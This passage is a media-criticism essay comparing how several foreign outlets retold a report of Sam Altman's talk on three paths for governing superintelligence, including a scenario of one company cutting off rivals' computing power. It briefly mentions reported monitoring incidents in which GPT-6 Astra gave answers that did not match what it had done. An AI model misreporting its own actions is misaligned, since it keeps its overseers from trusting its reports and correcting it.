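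Only 龙's headline mentions international regulation, but all five retellings start with the agency when they describe the paths in detail. 虎嗅网 reports that Altman also started with it. 新智元 reaches the agency later than the others. Its article first expresses astonishment that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might become one company, then recounts how Amodei turned down a merger in 2023.

In 新智元's headline, either one maker of the strongest AI is left, or someone melts the whole world's GPUs. That omits the agency and changes the threat, because Altman spoke of everyone *else's* GPUs. A company that melted all the world's GPUs would have none left to run its own AI. Yudkowsky's thought experiment did cover all GPUs, so the headline mixes his version with Altman's. The article itself keeps them apart, explaining that Yudkowsky's version uses microscopic machines to melt the GPUs, while Altman's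 uses money.

Semana ended a headline about three possible endings to the AI race with "Es terrible". A reader could easily think Altman was calling the race, or all three endings, terrible. The article's first paragraph makes clear that he objected to only one, but describes it as a single company gaining enough power to leave all its rivals behind. Every frontier lab, including OpenAI, is trying to get ahead of its rivals. Altman objected to a company using its lead to take away everyone else's computing power, which is much more extreme.

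The Spanish word *finales* also changes the meaning a little. In chess, an endgame is a stage of play that either side may still win, while a *final* is how something ends, so the headline makes the talk sound even more like a forecast than The Information's did. 龙's phrase "three futures" has a similar effect. 虎嗅网 wrote of three possible ways to govern superintelligence, which is closer to the "proposals" in The Information's summary.

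龙 wrote that Altman had, unusually, laid his cards on the table. That phrase usually means revealing one's own plans, but Altman mostly discussed other people's, as 龙's article also makes clear. The article devotes a section to whether the "Eliezer plan" was a dig at Anthropic, then turns directly to Anthropic's draft bill. This emphasis makes sense on a financial news site, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

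虎嗅网 focused more on who would hold power. It interpreted the three paths as giving control of superintelligence to an international body, a joint research organisation, or whichever company gets ahead first. This reading fits Altman's stated worry about concentrated power better than a headline about GPUs does.

These three Chinese articles differ from one another at least as much as they differ from the Pakistani and Colombian ones, so they are not evidence of a Chinese view of the talk. One article each from Pakistan and Colombia can't represent those countries' press either.

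### Accurate context

Some of the retellings added useful context to The Information's article. 虎嗅网 and 新智元 both went back to Yudkowsky's 2022 essay and told readers that he had not advocated burning GPUs. 虎嗅网 also gave one of his reasons, that tracking down every GPU in the world would take abilities that are themselves very hard to control. Without this context, a reader new to Yudkowsky would probably assume that he wanted a company to carry out the "Eliezer plan". Neither 龙 nor The News International mentions that he didn't.

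虎嗅网 and 新智元 also compared the "Demis plan" with Hassabis's recent proposal for an industry standards body, and concluded that Altman's version went much further. 虎嗅网 added that the thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill were not law.

虎嗅网 wrote two days after The Information and was able to add that Anthropic had updated its safety roadmap on 19 October with two policy goals. One was the promised framework on the speed of AI development. The other, due by 15 December, was a proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, including how much they should see and how to protect their independence. The proposal is relevant because an international agency would have to settle the same questions for its inspectors, although Altman is not reported to have mentioned it.

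The News International added that the White House task force had adopted its charter and was working on how companies should report breaches and rogue models. The task force had indeed recently adopted a charter. The Information had also connected the talk with Washington, writing that it came as the Trump administration set up its first system for policing "superintelligence" developers. 龙 repeated this and kept the quotation marks, but didn't explain that the administration uses the term for all AI. Readers could easily have thought that Washington was about to regulate the far more capable systems Altman was discussing.

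Even accurate background can mislead when it appears too close to the account of the talk. 虎嗅网 explains the agency by describing inspections that begin when a model reaches a certain level of capability. This closely resembles the 2023 essay by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, which the article discusses a few paragraphs later. A reader can't easily tell whether Altman repeated the idea to staff in October or 虎嗅网 added it as background. 新智元 went further and wrote that Altman was talking about endgames because AI models had just caused a series of incidents, but nobody has established that connection.

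### Claims without good support

The Information put the phrase about melting GPUs in quotation marks and, judging by the detailed retellings, explained it as a company using its wealth to deprive others of computing power. The News International kept the quotation marks and added that rivals would be starved of hardware. 新智元 dropped them in its opening lines and wrote that the company would take its earnings and melt everybody's GPUs, which sounds like physical destruction. The article explains only much later that the company would cut off its competitors' computing power. In an article carried by the investment site PEdaily, Jiqizhixin, another Chinese AI outlet, wrote of paralysing rivals' hardware. That sounds more like sabotage than like buying up the supply. No account of the talk reports Altman describing a weapon or a cyberattack.

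Press reports also made the merger sound more definite as the story spread. The news flash from 新浪财经 credited Altman with proposing it. 新智元 noted near the top of its article that the industry had already discussed the idea, but later wrote that Altman had put OpenAI and Anthropic into the same merger plan. One of its section headings contrasts the two companies' talk of merging with their fight over valuations, but Anthropic is not known to have talked about merging in 2026.

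虎嗅网 overstated the talk more subtly, writing that Altman had moved extreme ideas from AI safety debates onto OpenAI's practical strategic agenda. The one-year deadline partly supports this, because a company that has to choose between options is treating them as more than a thought experiment. But Altman said he had included the single-company path, the most extreme of the three, only for completeness. That path probably wasn't on the agenda, though the agency and perhaps the merger were.

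The News International wrote that the agency would audit systems before release. Semana later wrote that the proposal would allow checks on what systems can do before their launch, as well as controls on the resources used to build them. The Information's article may have mentioned such checks, or Semana may have taken the detail from an earlier retelling. Both outlets could also have made the same guess, because testing a product before it goes on sale is an obvious job for a safety agency.

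The other retellings make it less likely that Altman described such audits. 龙, whose account is the fullest, mentions only an organisation that enforces safety standards. 虎嗅网 says the talk left unclear whether companies would have to cooperate with independent audits. If that is right, The News International answered a question that Altman had left open. It also wrote that he saw global oversight as the most balanced approach to safety. No other account gives this as his reason, and it may be the newspaper's own explanation.

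Many of the mistakes are in headlines and summaries, where writers have the least room to qualify their claims. 龙's summary overstates both Altman's support for the agency and the evidence for a dig at Anthropic. 虎嗅网's list of key points about OpenAI's October monitoring incidents suggests that both models gave answers that didn't match what they had done, but the article correctly attributes this only to GPT-6 Astra. Semana's headline calls Altman the creator of ChatGPT, although its first paragraph correctly identifies him as OpenAI's chief executive.

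### Altman's preference and the deadline

Although 新智元 had the most excitable headline of the five retellings, it alone clearly kept the qualification that Altman *appeared* to favour the agency, and attributed it to the two people with knowledge of the meeting. This wording probably comes from The Information, since writers who retell a story are more likely to drop a qualification than to invent one.

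Semana wrote that Altman *habría favorecido* the agency. Spanish-language journalists use this conditional form for things they haven't confirmed themselves, much as The News International used "reportedly". Both forms mark the information as secondhand. But a newspaper could also write "reportedly" about something Altman had announced plainly, so readers can't tell from the word that his preference was an impression. 龙 and 虎嗅网 wrote that he leaned towards the agency, which suggests a mild preference but presents it as fact.

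The News International's wording is also briefly misleading. It says that Altman "reportedly favors this path" immediately after describing the "Eliezer plan", so "this path" at first appears to mean that plan. The rest of the sentence shows that it means global oversight, and the next paragraph quotes Altman calling the single-company path terrible.

At least two of the five retellings, those by 龙 and 虎嗅网, reported that OpenAI had a year to decide which path to push for. The News International left this out, although it included Altman's remark that OpenAI must not lose ground. The omission matters more than most of the errors in wording, because without the deadline Altman seems to be speculating about the distant future, when the talk is about a decision OpenAI has to make by October 2027. Outsiders can later check whether it made one.

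虎嗅网 softened the deadline in its summary, where Altman *hopes* to settle on a direction within a year. In the article, he believes OpenAI *must* decide within that year. If OpenAI has not chosen by October 2027, it will have missed a deadline only under the article's wording.

### Several articles with one source

None of these outlets claims to have spoken to anyone who was at the meeting. They all rely on The Information, which relied on two people, so the number of articles doesn't make the story more likely to be true. If there is a 10 percent chance that the two sources misremembered one of Altman's remarks, the chance is still 10 percent after five outlets repeat it. If a second newsroom had found an equally reliable, independent source, the chance that both newsrooms were wrong would be only 1 percent.

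The retellings are better evidence of what The Information published where they agree. Agreement from a later retelling is weaker evidence, because its writer can copy an earlier retelling instead of the original. Semana's article came out eight days after The Information's, when several other versions were already online.

A recording, a statement from OpenAI, or a report by a newsroom with its own sources in the meeting would settle much more. It would be especially useful to know how Altman introduced the three paths, because the retellings differ on whether he was answering a question about slowing AI down.
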